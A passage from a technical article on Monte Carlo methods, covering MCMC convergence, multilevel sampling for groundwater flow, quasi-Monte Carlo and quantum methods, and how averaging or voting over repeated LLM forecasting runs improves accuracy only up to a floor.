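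A stuck chain matters more for some questions than for others. For HIV, five of the ten chains dated the origin of subtype B to around 1960, which fits the hypothesis that Haitian professionals who had worked in the newly independent Congo carried the virus to Haiti. The other five gave a significantly earlier date, which counts against that hypothesis. A researcher who ran only one chain could have published either conclusion. But estimates of how the virus populations grew and shrank hardly differed between chains, and the first 10 million steps gave virtually the same answer as the full analysis.

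Metropolis coupling can be a better use of extra compute than a longer run of the same chain. It adds "hot" chains, which sample the posterior raised to a power below one, the opposite of a cold posterior. This makes the valleys shallower, and the main chain can cross them by swapping places with a hot chain. On the 27-species dataset, Whidden and Matsen recorded four crossings in 100 million steps of a single chain, and more than 4,000 in 12 million steps with four coupled chains. On easier datasets, the gain was too small to justify four times the computing. Coupling is also not always enough, since the analyses in Harrington and colleagues' survey already used it.

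Some researchers run out of time before their chains converge. *Phylogeny of Bacterial and Archaeal Genomes Using Conserved Genes* describes an analysis that its team abandoned after about 18 months of processor time. The disagreement between chains was still at least 16 times the usual limit, and the team could not tell whether the chains would ever converge.

### Hard in the worst case

Better methods avoid this exponential growth in many of these examples, but no known method avoids it in all of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, Cooper (1990) proved that calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard in networks where each variable depends directly on some of the others. A method that did this efficiently for every network would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient solution. Most computer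 scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Accepting an estimate instead of an exact probability does not help in the worst case. Dagum and Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* that even estimating a probability to within a fixed error of less than 50 percentage points is NP-hard.

A small example shows why. A logic puzzle has 100 switches and a list of rules about which combinations are allowed. Someone sets the switches at random and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, an alarm sounds when the switches satisfy every rule. If it lands tails, the alarm sounds only when 110 further coins all land heads. Given that the alarm has sounded, the probability that the first coin landed heads is at least 99.9% if the puzzle has a solution and zero if it has none. Anyone who could estimate this probability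 to within 49 percentage points would therefore know whether the puzzle can be solved.

Without the alarm, a program can simulate the whole network and count how often something happens, and the square-root law applies however many variables there are. Sampling becomes difficult when the program has to condition on an observation that may turn up only once in 2¹⁰⁰ simulations. The 2015 objector who spoke of exponentially more time and appealed to computational complexity was right about problems like this.

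Most real problems are easier. The alarm doesn't indicate when 99 of the switches are right, but real observations usually fit a partly correct answer better than a wrong one, so an MCMC chain can improve step by step. Real variables also tend to depend on only a few neighbours. If the dependencies form a chain or a tree, a program can often calculate the exact answer by working from one end to the other, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of variables. In phylogenetics, *Fast Convergence of MCMC Algorithms for Phylogenetic Reconstruction with Homogeneous Data* (2010) covers the contrasting case to Mossel and Vigoda's mixtures, in which closely related species share a single history and the MCMC chains converge quickly.

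Sampling can be easy even when the number of possibilities is huge. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider paths from one corner of a square grid to the opposite one, moving only up or right. A 100-by-100 grid has about 10⁵⁹ such paths. A program can draw paths by tossing a coin at every junction until the path reaches the top or right edge, and then weight them so that each path counts equally. The coin tosses already produce nearly the right mix, so e^D is only about 4. e^D grows with the square root of the grid's width, so a grid 100 times as wide would need only about ten times as many draws.

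## Groundwater risk: a better method instead of more draws

Having many unknowns does little harm when a program can draw from the posterior directly, as it can for underground rock. If radioactive waste leaks from a buried store, groundwater can carry it away at a speed that depends on how easily water passes through the rock. Geologists can measure this only where they have drilled. A program can map the rest by filling in random values consistent with the measurements. One map may take more than a thousand random numbers, but drawing it is easy compared with the rest of the calculation.

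The program then has to calculate on a grid how water would flow through the ground shown in each map. A coarse grid gives a slightly wrong answer no matter how many maps the program draws. A more accurate estimate therefore needs both more draws and a finer grid, which takes more computing for each draw.

### Thirty-nine boreholes

*Conditional Multilevel Monte Carlo Simulation of Groundwater Flow in the Culebra Dolomite* (Park and Cliffe, 2014) studies the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a radioactive waste repository in New Mexico, using measurements from 39 boreholes in an area of 21.5 by 30.5 kilometres. The rock let water through about 20 million times as easily at the most permeable borehole as at the least permeable one.

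To make one draw, their program interpolates between the boreholes and adds random variation that shrinks to zero at each borehole. It then solves for the water pressure everywhere, follows a particle from the centre of the site to its boundary, and records the logarithm of the travel time. The draws are independent, so autocorrelation wastes no computing.

Conditioning the maps on the borehole measurements cut the variance of the log travel time by a factor of 16 to 64, which extra draws could not have done. The standard deviation became four to eight times smaller.

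Park and Cliffe treated some other properties of the rock as known, including its porosity, which they set at 0.16. In their model, travel time is proportional to porosity. If the true porosity were 0.12, every travel time would be a quarter shorter, and its base-10 logarithm would be 0.125 lower. That difference is 25 times the smallest error they aimed for in their timing tests, 0.005.

### Why plain sampling does worse than the square-root law

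Let N be the number of draws, V the variance of the result from one draw and M the number of cells in the grid. The expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = V/N + (grid error)²

The grid error usually shrinks as a power of the number of cells, M^(−α), while the computing for one draw grows as M^γ. To bring the total error down to ε, we can let each part contribute ε²/2. The first part then needs N proportional to ε⁻², and the second needs M proportional to ε^(−1/α). Multiplying the number of draws by the computing for each gives

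total computing ∝ ε^(−2 − γ/α)

The square-root law on its own would give ε⁻². The extra γ/α comes from the grid.

In *Multilevel Monte Carlo Methods and Applications to Elliptic PDEs with Random Coefficients* (2011), Cliffe, Giles and colleagues measured these rates for water flowing across a square of rock with random properties. They found α to be about 0.875, and γ is about 1 with an efficient solver. One more correct digit therefore takes 100 times as many draws, each on a grid with about 14 times as many cells, so roughly 1,400 times the computing.

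### Many coarse runs and a few fine ones

Multilevel Monte Carlo avoids most of this extra work. Suppose the program calculates the flow through the same random map twice, on a coarse grid and on a fine one. Write Q₀ for the coarse result and Q₁ for the fine one. Averages add up, so

average of Q₁ = average of Q₀ + average of (Q₁ − Q₀)

The program estimates the two averages on the right separately. Coarse runs take little compute, so it can do many of them. The correction needs fine runs, but both grids use the same map, so the two results usually rise and fall together. Their difference varies little, and a few draws are enough to estimate its average.

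Suppose a fine run takes 256 times as much computing as a coarse one, as it would if the grids had 128 and 8 cells along each side. Suppose also that the results have a standard deviation of 1 and the differences between paired fine and coarse results have a standard deviation of 0.1. For a standard error of 0.01, plain sampling needs 10,000 fine runs, which take as much computing as 2.56 million coarse runs. The two-level method needs about 26,000 coarse runs and 162 pairs, which together take as much computing as about 68,000 coarse runs, or about 1/38 as much as plain sampling.

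With more grids, the program adds a correction for each step from one grid to the next:

average of Q_L = average of Q₀ + sum of the averages of (Q_ℓ − Q_{ℓ−1}), for ℓ = 1 to L

The method starts with the coarsest grid and uses a trial batch to estimate how much the results vary. It then makes the number of draws at each level proportional to √(variance ÷ computing per draw), which minimises the total computing. If the latest correction suggests the remaining grid error is too large, it adds a finer grid and repeats the process.

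Giles (2008), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo Path Simulation*, proved how much computing this takes. The paper concerned the prices of financial options, where the program follows a random path through time and the length of the time step, h, plays the part of the grid. Let P be the exact result for a path and P_ℓ the result with step h_ℓ, where each level divides the previous step by a fixed whole number. The theorem has four conditions, with positive constants c₁, c₂, c₃ and β, and with α at least ½:

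1. The average of P_ℓ differs from the average of P by at most c₁h_ℓ^α.
2. The estimates at different levels are independent, and each is correct on average for its own term in the sum.
3. The estimate at level ℓ, from N_ℓ draws, has a variance of at most c₂h_ℓ^β/N_ℓ.
4. The computing at level ℓ is at most c₃N_ℓ/h_ℓ.

For any target error ε below 1/e, or about 0.37, there is then a choice of levels and draws that meets the target with computing of at most a constant times

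- ε⁻² if β > 1
- ε⁻²(log ε)² if β = 1
- ε^(−2 − (1−β)/α) if β < 1

The exponent β describes how fast the variance of the corrections falls as the steps get finer. When β is above 1, the variance falls faster than the computing per draw rises. Most of the computing is then done on the coarsest level, and the total grows as if every draw took the same amount. So at best the method matches the square-root law. In *Variance Reduced Multilevel Monte Carlo Path Simulation*, Belomestny and Nagapetyan (2014) propose combining it with other variance reduction to make the total grow more slowly than ε⁻².

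Cliffe and colleagues extended the theorem to grids by comparing β with γ instead of with 1. The table shows how much more computing each problem needs to reduce the error from 0.01 to 0.001, according to these formulas.

| Problem | Plain sampling | Multilevel |
|---|---|---|
| Option whose value changes smoothly | 1,000 times | 225 times |
| Option that pays all or nothing | 1,000 times | 320 times |
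| Flow through rock, two dimensions | 1,400 times | 225 times |
| Flow through rock, three dimensions (projected) | 5,200 times | 370 times |
| Travel time at the New Mexico site | 3,400 times | 240 times |

Multilevel sampling saves less when estimating a probability than when estimating an average travel time. The estimated chance that waste reaches the boundary within 10,000 years is an average over maps, each counted as 1 if the waste arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't. For most maps, the coarse and fine grids give the same answer, so the correction is zero. But when the travel time is close to 10,000 years, one grid may give a 1 and the other a 0. These few maps keep the corrections variable, which reduces the savings.

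### Measured savings

Cliffe and colleagues found that, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, plain sampling needed 20 times as much computing as multilevel sampling with four levels to reach the same simulation error. With a less efficient solver, which took relatively longer on fine grids, it needed 67 times as much. With about the same computing, the standard error was 0.00037 for plain sampling and 0.00007 for multilevel sampling.

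The coarsest grid's cells shouldn't be larger than the distance over which the rock's properties stay similar. If they are, the coarse result is only weakly related to the fine one, and the extra level wastes computing time. At the New Mexico site, Park and Cliffe had to leave out every grid with fewer than 32 cells along a side. The borehole data had made the travel times so much less variable that, on coarser grids, the corrections varied more than the travel times themselves.

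Their run times also grew faster than the formula predicts. Halving the target error from 0.01 to 0.005 should have taken about five times as long, but the time rose almost thirteenfold, from 33 minutes to nearly seven hours. The formula describes a smooth trend, and run time will probably jump above it when a program has to add a whole new grid to meet its target.

Sampling is harder when the data are water pressures instead of direct measurements of the rock. The program can no longer draw suitable maps directly, so it needs a Markov chain, and it must solve the flow equation for every proposed map, including those it rejects. *A Hierarchical Multilevel Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithm* (Dodwell, Ketelsen and colleagues, 2013) runs a long chain on the coarsest grid and, at regular intervals, passes the chain's current position to the next grid as a proposal. The finer chain accepts or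 rejects the proposal by comparing how well the map fits the pressures on both grids. Because the coarse posterior resembles the fine one, the finer chains accept most proposals, and their draws are nearly independent. In a test with five grids, the autocorrelation time was 136 on the coarsest and 1.23 on the finest.

The finest grid needed only about 562 solutions of the flow equation, compared with about 4 million for an ordinary chain. The saving was smaller than these counts suggest because the coarsest grid needed 40 million solutions. Each took 1/250 of the computing of a solution on the finest grid, so together they equal 160,000 of those, which alone limits the saving to a factor of about 25. Dodwell and colleagues report savings of 10 to 50 times. They generated the pressures from their own model, so the test measured computing and could not reveal any model error.

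In theory, Dodwell and colleagues' method reduces the growth in computing by one power of 1/ε. In two dimensions, one more digit of accuracy would take about 1,000 times as much computing instead of 10,000. The measured growth was even slower, close to ε⁻², but they expect it to be faster at smaller errors.

*Efficient subsampling-rate selection for practical Multilevel Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Guilliams, Vanmechelen and Samaey, 2026) describes a way to reduce the computing further. Dodwell and colleagues wait one autocorrelation time between proposals to make the proposals nearly independent, whereas Guilliams and colleagues choose a shorter wait so that the coarse and fine chains reach their target errors at about the same time. In a test on a bending beam, the best wait was about ten steps. It substantially reduced the computing but left a bias of about 0.0007 in the correction between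 the two grids, nearly seven times the simulation error. This bias was less than half the estimated grid error of 0.00185, but more draws at the same wait would not remove it.

Researchers have also used the multilevel idea for more than sampling from physical models. *Multilevel neural simulation-based inference* (2025) applies it to neural networks that learn from simulations to estimate a posterior, which moves much of the computation into training. *A multilevel sketch-and-solve method for overdetermined least squares problems* (2026) adapts it to finding the best fit for a system with more equations than unknowns.

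### Four other ways to improve on plain sampling

Multilevel sampling grew out of an older method, control variates. Suppose we want the average of f over random inputs and already know the average of a similar function g. We can write f as g + (f − g), so only the average of f − g needs sampling. As *Foundations of Monte Carlo methods and stochastic simulations* (2022) shows, the standard error is then

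σ(f − g) / √N

where σ(f − g) is the standard deviation of the difference. If f and g have a correlation of 0.95 and we scale g to fit as well as possible, the variance falls by about 90%, so the same error takes a tenth as many draws. But halving the error still takes four times as many. *An Introduction to Multilevel Monte Carlo for Option Valuation* (2015) describes the multilevel method as a control variate applied repeatedly. Each coarser run serves as g, and the program estimates its average instead of knowing it in advance.

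Antithetic sampling pairs each random map with its mirror image, in which unusually permeable rock becomes unusually impermeable. Their errors partly cancel. At the New Mexico site, this reduced the multilevel method's run time by 30% to 37%, but Park and Cliffe found that it did not change how quickly the required computing grows as the target error shrinks.

Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random draws with points that cover the possibilities evenly. If a program draws 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, the share below 0.3 has a standard error of 0.0145. If it uses 1,000 evenly spaced numbers instead, the error is at most 0.0005. With several inputs, an even pattern is harder to design, but for smooth problems the error can still shrink almost as fast as 1/N.

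Evenly spread points are limited by the number of inputs. The classical error bound for d inputs is proportional to (log N)^d/N, which rises with N until N reaches e^d, or about 10⁴³ points for 100 inputs. In practice, the method often does much better because only a few inputs have much effect, a property known as low effective dimension. Groundwater problems have this property when the rock changes gradually over long distances. Cliffe and colleagues show that when it changes over short distances, many of the random numbers describing the map matter about equally. Giles, Kuo and Sloan's *Combining Sparse Grids, Multilevel MC and QMC for Elliptic PDEs* uses evenly spread points together with several grids for flow problems of this kind.

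In theory, the error of quantum amplitude estimation shrinks as 1/N even when the function is not smooth or has many inputs. A quantum computer prepares a combination of all the possible outcomes, in which the event has probability p = sin²θ. Applying k interference steps, like those in Grover's quantum search algorithm, then makes the angle about 2k times as large, so a fixed error in reading the final angle gives an error in θ that shrinks as 1/k. Montanaro (2015), in *Quantum speedup of Monte Carlo methods*, extended this to averages in general and showed that, apart from logarithmic factors, no quantum method can do better.

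However, a quantum computer has to run the whole simulation at every step. To save time, a quantum run must take much less than 1/ε times as long as an ordinary one, where ε is the error, according to *Quantum data encoding as a distinct abstraction layer* (2024). For an error of 0.001, that means much less than 1,000 times as long. The steps must also follow one another within a single computation, whereas ordinary draws can run on thousands of processors at once. *Prospects and challenges of quantum finance* (2020) placed useful speedups in the era of large error-corrected machines, reported only toy demonstrations, and noted that the fair comparison is with improved classical methods. *Connecting Quantum Computing with Classical Stochastic Simulation* (2025) describes the same quadratic speedup, so the theoretical gain has not grown.

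The next table compares the methods on a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. For the last two rows, we assume that the error is exactly 1/N.

| Method | Draws for an error of 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Control variate, correlation 0.95 | 975 | 97,500 | 9.75 million |
| Quasi-Monte Carlo at its best | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
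| Quantum amplitude estimation, in theory | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Even at 1/N, each further digit takes ten times as many draws.

### Why smoothness helps less with many inputs

Could a clever enough classical method do better than all of these? The mathematician Nikolai Bakhvalov answered this in 1959 for functions of d inputs with s bounded derivatives. *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (2014) gives the result. For the hardest function of this kind, the best error that any random method can guarantee on average, using N evaluations, shrinks as

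N^(−(1/2 + s/d))

The reason is that N evaluations leave gaps. If we divide the space of inputs into 2N equal cells, at least N contain no evaluation. The function could have a small bump, up or down, in each empty cell, and the evaluations would miss it. A cell is about N^(−1/d) wide, so a bump in a function with s bounded derivatives can be only about N^(−s/d) high. The cell fills about 1/N of the space, so its bump changes the average by about N^(−1−s/d). If the bumps point up or down at random, N of them together change the average by about √N times as much, which is Bakhvalov's rate.

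A control variate that improves as N grows can reach this rate. The program uses half its evaluations to build an approximation g, whose error is about N^(−s/d), and the other half to estimate that error by sampling, which contributes the usual factor of 1/√N. The guarantee is for the average over many runs, so a single run can do worse. *Linear Monte Carlo quadrature with optimal confidence intervals* (2023) tested the method on functions with two inputs and two derivatives. The largest error in 1,000 runs shrank almost as slowly as the error of a method with no randomness, but it shrank faster when the program also spread its random points evenly over the cells.

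With many inputs, s/d is close to zero, and almost nothing remains of the advantage over the square-root law. For functions with two derivatives, the theorem gives these figures:

| Inputs | Error shrinks as | Evaluations needed for one more digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−2.5) | 2.5 times as many |
| 2 | N^(−1.5) | 4.6 times |
| 10 | N^(−0.7) | 27 times |
| 100 | N^(−0.52) | 84 times |
| 1,400 | N^(−0.501) | 99 times |

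The last row has as many inputs as Cliffe and colleagues used to describe one two-dimensional map of rock. Plain sampling would need 100 times as many draws.

If a function has one input, a million evenly spaced evaluations are about a millionth of the input's range apart. With ten inputs, a grid of a million points has only about four values of each input, and with 100 inputs, fewer than two. Knowing that the function is smooth then helps little, because hardly any point has a near neighbour to compare it with.

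The theorem is about the hardest function in the class, and real problems are often easier. If nearly all the variation comes from three of 1,400 inputs, a method that concentrates on those three can do almost as well as if there were only three inputs. Dividing the space into equal cells and sampling within each is a simple way to reach Bakhvalov's rate for functions with one derivative. *Adaptive stratified Monte Carlo using decision trees* (2025) starts from this method and uses decision trees to adapt the cells to the function. This can save many evaluations when the function changes sharply in only a few places, but no choice of cells can achieve the fast rates in the top rows of the table for every function of 1,400 inputs.

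## Language models forecasting events: what repeated runs add

Most of the programs described so far draw samples from a model that somebody wrote down, such as a formula for polling errors or an equation for groundwater. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has modelled. It often gives a different number when asked the same question again, and the average of ten replies tends to be more accurate than a single reply. In a study from November 2026, however, unlimited further replies would have improved the ten-reply score by less than 1%.

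### Asking for a probability

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model received the question, the forecast date of 3 December 2025, the exact conditions for a yes, and summaries of ten news articles published by that date. It was instructed to think through the evidence and finish with a number between 0 and 1.

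Other systems do their own research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a commercial one, FutureSearch, estimating the probability that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave an estimate of 7%.

The replies vary because an LLM writes one word or part of a word at a time and picks each at random, weighted by probability. A different word early on can lead to a different search, article and argument. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that some runs missed a key piece of information, while others relied too heavily on a wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past).

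Each run is one draw from the distribution of answers the system could give to a question. Averaging the runs is a form of Monte Carlo estimation, and the average converges to the system's mean answer. If half of all runs would produce 20% and half 40%, the average approaches 30%. But nobody has specified a prior and a likelihood that would make 30% a posterior, and the true probability may be different.

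### A floor plus V/N

Suppose the runs on one question have a mean of μ and a variance of σ². Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and write p̄ for the average of N independent runs. As in the coin example, the expected squared error has two parts, one that stays the same however many runs there are and one for simulation error:

expected (p̄ − y)² = (μ − y)² + σ²/N

Averaging over all the questions in a test gives the Brier score:

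expected Brier score with N runs = floor + V/N

The floor is the score of the system's mean answers, and V is the average variance between runs on the same question. In the (1 + 1/N) result, one variance determined both the floor and the penalty for having few draws. Here each run produces a probability instead of a single simulated outcome, so the floor and the penalty are separate, and V can be small even when the floor is high.

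Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds questions about future events. The model could search the web, but only for pages published before each question appeared, and prediction markets were off limits. One run scored 0.1517 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417. That gives two equations:

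floor + V = 0.1517

floor + V/10 = 0.1417

Subtracting one from the other gives a V of 0.011, so runs on the same question typically differed from their mean by about 10 percentage points. The floor is 0.1406.

| Runs averaged | Expected Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1517 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1461 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1428 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1417 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.1407 | 99% |
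| Unlimited | 0.1406 | 100% |

Unlimited further runs would improve the score by about 0.0011. This figure is rough because 0.1517 is the score of a single run, which is also one of the ten in the average. Luck in that run could easily make V a quarter larger or smaller, which would put the remaining gain between about 0.0008 and 0.0014.

In the same study, the model's mean answers were far from a posterior. Yuan and colleagues had the model forecast sets of outcomes in which exactly one outcome must happen, so the probabilities in each set should add up to 100%. The average squared distance from that total was 0.224 for single runs and 0.176 for ten-run means. This measure also follows the formula, with a floor of 0.171, so even with unlimited runs, a typical set's total would be about 41 percentage points above or below 100%.

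To measure the effect of ensemble size, Alur and colleagues collected 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 prediction-market questions, then repeatedly averaged random subsets of different sizes. The score improved sharply from one forecast to five and only modestly from five to 15. The formula predicts this, since averaging five forecasts should capture 80% of the possible gain and averaging 15 should capture 93%.

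On an older set of 498 ForecastBench questions, single runs scored 0.1182 and ten-run means scored 0.1140, which implies a floor of about 0.1135. Another comparison in the same report gives 0.1199 for single runs, which would lower the floor only to 0.1133. Taking the median of the ten runs, or dropping the highest and lowest before averaging, gave almost the same score as the plain mean.

### Getting below the floor

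Alur and colleagues found that LLMs hedge, so a model may forecast 60% when the evidence supports 85%. More runs would not fix this. A simple correction is to multiply the log odds by a fixed number, which pushes every forecast away from 50%. Their multiplier, √3, turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. This improved the ten-run mean's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about ten times the improvement that unlimited further runs would have given, and took almost no computing.

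The correction depends on how much the system hedges. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same multiplier to single runs of GPT-5.1, the score got 1.7% worse. This may be partly because stretching a single run's forecast also stretches its random error.

Another approach is to have a model read all the runs. Alur and colleagues tried three versions of this on the 498 questions. A model that picked the best of ten forecasts scored 0.1191, barely better than no aggregation. A model that wrote its own forecast after reading the ten scored 0.1168, still worse than their plain average, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers. The third version looked for disagreements between the runs and searched the web to settle them. It scored 0.1125, slightly below the estimated floor for averaging, and was the only version that collected new evidence.

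Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them, along with forecasts for about six related questions. It scored 0.1375, compared with the floor of 0.1406. Its lead over the ten-run mean could be chance, since a gap that large would arise about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. The model had learned from the outcomes of earlier questions, so it too had data that the original runs lacked. When it saw only the probabilities, it scored 0.1476.

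### Models with different mistakes

Repeated runs of one model share its mistakes. Another model may make different ones, and an exact identity shows what that is worth. For B forecasts p₁ to p_B with an average of p̄,

(p̄ − y)² = average of (p_b − y)² − average of (p_b − p̄)²

The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their disagreement. Suppose one model forecasts 60%, another forecasts 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is their disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the two forecasts from 70%.

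For runs of a single model, the expected disagreement is V(1 − 1/N), so the identity leads back to floor + V/N. Different models can disagree much more than that. Suppose that several models' mean answers differ from the best attainable probability by the same typical amount, with a mean square of E, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging M of them leaves

E × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

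If ρ is 0.9, a second model removes 5% of this error, and unlimited models remove 10%. If ρ is 0.3, a second model removes 35%. Adding models therefore also has a limit, ρE, which is the error from mistakes that all the models share.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested which five forecasts make the best average, using 113 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament and five models, one of them specially trained for forecasting. The best combination took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

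Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its errors were less like the other models'. Leaving it out of the combined forecast lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because either could replace the other.

Aitchison and colleagues drew only three forecasts per model, so they never tested five forecasts from the best model. Five probably wouldn't have won, since going from three runs to five removes only another 13% of V. A bigger weakness is that they chose the best of 101 combinations using the same 113 questions they scored it on, which exaggerates its lead.

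Other tests show smaller gains. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast the 104 matches of a football tournament, and their average forecast beat the typical model's by just 0.0047. By the identity, this gain equals the models' disagreement. Spread over win, draw and loss, it means a model's probabilities typically differed from the average by only four percentage points.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 forecasting models in 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs, so some of the winning pairs probably benefited from luck. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

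In *ForecastGym* (2026), a November benchmark, the mean of four models scored 0.219 and the best single model 0.217, where lower is better. The prediction market's price scored 0.176, and mixing the models' forecasts into it made the score slightly worse. Mixing did help on Alur and colleagues' market questions. The market scored 0.111 and their system 0.126, but a mixture with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. Their system had information that the market lacked, or at least made different errors.

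### Votes settle on the favourite answer

Many questions have answers that can't sensibly be averaged. If five runs on a maths problem answer 12 and four answer 30, their mean of 20 is useless. The usual method is to return the most common answer.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with its other answers scattered. A vote that picks the most common answer is right only about 11% of the time with 100 runs, and almost never with 1,000. But the chance that at least one run is right rises to 97% with ten runs and keeps growing with more. Coverage is the share of problems on which at least one run is right.

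Brown and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from the models of the time. Coverage kept rising, but voting levelled off after several hundred answers. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the results in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). On school maths problems, a model with 8 billion weights reached 100% coverage, while voting levelled off at 87%.

Bay and Yearick also examined 256 answers from an even smaller model to each of 500 harder problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about the 64th answer, and further answers hardly changed it, while coverage reached 88%. More than half of the problems that voting got right were ones where the model was right less than half the time. The right answer still won on those problems because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

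Finding a model's most common answer takes more runs when the top two answers are close. If their shares are 60% and 10%, about seven runs put the leader two standard errors ahead. If the shares are 40% and 30%, it takes about 280. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) save computing by stopping early when the first few answers agree and continuing when the vote is close. Their method approaches the result of an unlimited vote. One of their models was still improving between ten and 100 runs on all four problem sets plotted, so Bay and Yearick's limit of a few dozen doesn't hold for every model.

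Combining votes from different models can change which answer wins. Suppose model A gives the right answer 40% of the time and the wrong answer X 45% of the time, while model B gives the right answer 35% of the time and the wrong answer Y 50% of the time. With enough votes, either model alone would select its wrong answer. If half the votes come from each model, the right answer gets 37.5%, Y gets 25% and X gets 22.5%. Komiyama and colleagues found that, with unlimited votes, one model solved 90% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics contest and another solved 73%, while a weighted mixture solved 93.3%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the mixture's lead over the better model is one problem.

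Across a whole set of questions, voting can help at first and then hurt. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out every possible pattern for questions with two possible answers. If a model is right with probability q on some question, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the chance of a correct majority by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × (q(1 − q))ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below it, so each question moves in only one direction. The middle factor shrinks more slowly when q is near one half, so these questions keep moving for longer.

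In one of Liu's examples, q, the chance that a single run is right, is 0.8 on 60% of the questions and 0.3 on the rest. A single run is therefore right 60% of the time overall. Taking the majority vote of five runs raises this to 63%, because the gains on the first group outweigh the losses on the second. As the number of votes grows without limit, accuracy returns to 60%, because it approaches 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

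*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) gives a partial test for predicting whether voting will help. The model is run twice on each of a set of questions with known answers. If questions where exactly one run is right outnumber those where both are wrong by more than two to one, voting over three runs is guaranteed to be more accurate on average than a single run. The test can miss cases where voting helps, including the example above, and it may not help much in predicting the effect of unlimited votes.

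### A separate limit on measuring accuracy

Bay and Yearick describe another limit, which concerns measuring how good a model is and has nothing to do with choosing an answer. Suppose a tester wants to know a model's average accuracy on a certain kind of problem and runs it n times on each problem. The effective number of attempts per problem is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is now the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In Brown and colleagues' data, ρ was between 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at one problem said about as much about average accuracy as single attempts at two different problems. The tester should add problems instead of attempts.

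This correlation exists because some problems are harder than others. On any one problem, the attempts are practically independent. Bay and Yearick measured a remaining correlation of 0.0007 on the 500 harder problems. Voting stopped improving accuracy on those problems because the model's most common answer was often wrong, and this would happen even if the correlation were zero.

### What a reliable checker changes

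Coverage is useful to someone who can recognise a right answer. A programmer can run code against tests, and a proof assistant can check each step of a proof. With a perfect checker, the small model in Bay and Yearick's example would solve 88% of the problems instead of 45%, and further runs could raise that figure.

The returns still diminish because the remaining problems are the ones the model rarely or never solves. Bay and Yearick show that if the model's success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of the number of runs. If that power is one half, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many runs, just as halving simulation error does.

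A checker also has to be much more reliable than the model. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right and the checker always passes it, but the checker also passes 1% of wrong answers. Then only about 9% of the answers that pass are right, no matter how many runs there are. If the checker instead passes only one in a million wrong answers, about 99.9% of the answers that pass are right.

Forecasting has no such checker until the outcome is known. The model that picked the best of ten forecasts was meant to serve as one, but it did worse than averaging. Even a forecast that lands on the right side of 50% may have been a poor estimate of the probability.

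### More runs, longer reasoning or more evidence

A forecaster with more compute can repeat the run, let the model reason for longer in each run, or have it search for more evidence. More runs reduce V/N. Longer reasoning can lower the floor by making better use of the evidence the model already has, so it is more like reducing approximation error. Searching for evidence is the only one of the three that adds data.

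There is little direct evidence on how longer reasoning affects forecasts. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one model with five scoring formulas as the reward and tested them on 965 questions. The table shows the length of the copies' answers in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training reward | Average tokens | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasting training | 663 | 0.186 |
| Spherical | 363 | 0.168 |
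| Logarithmic | 454 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 790 | 0.168 |
| Brier | 1,089 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) | 2,692 | 0.173 |

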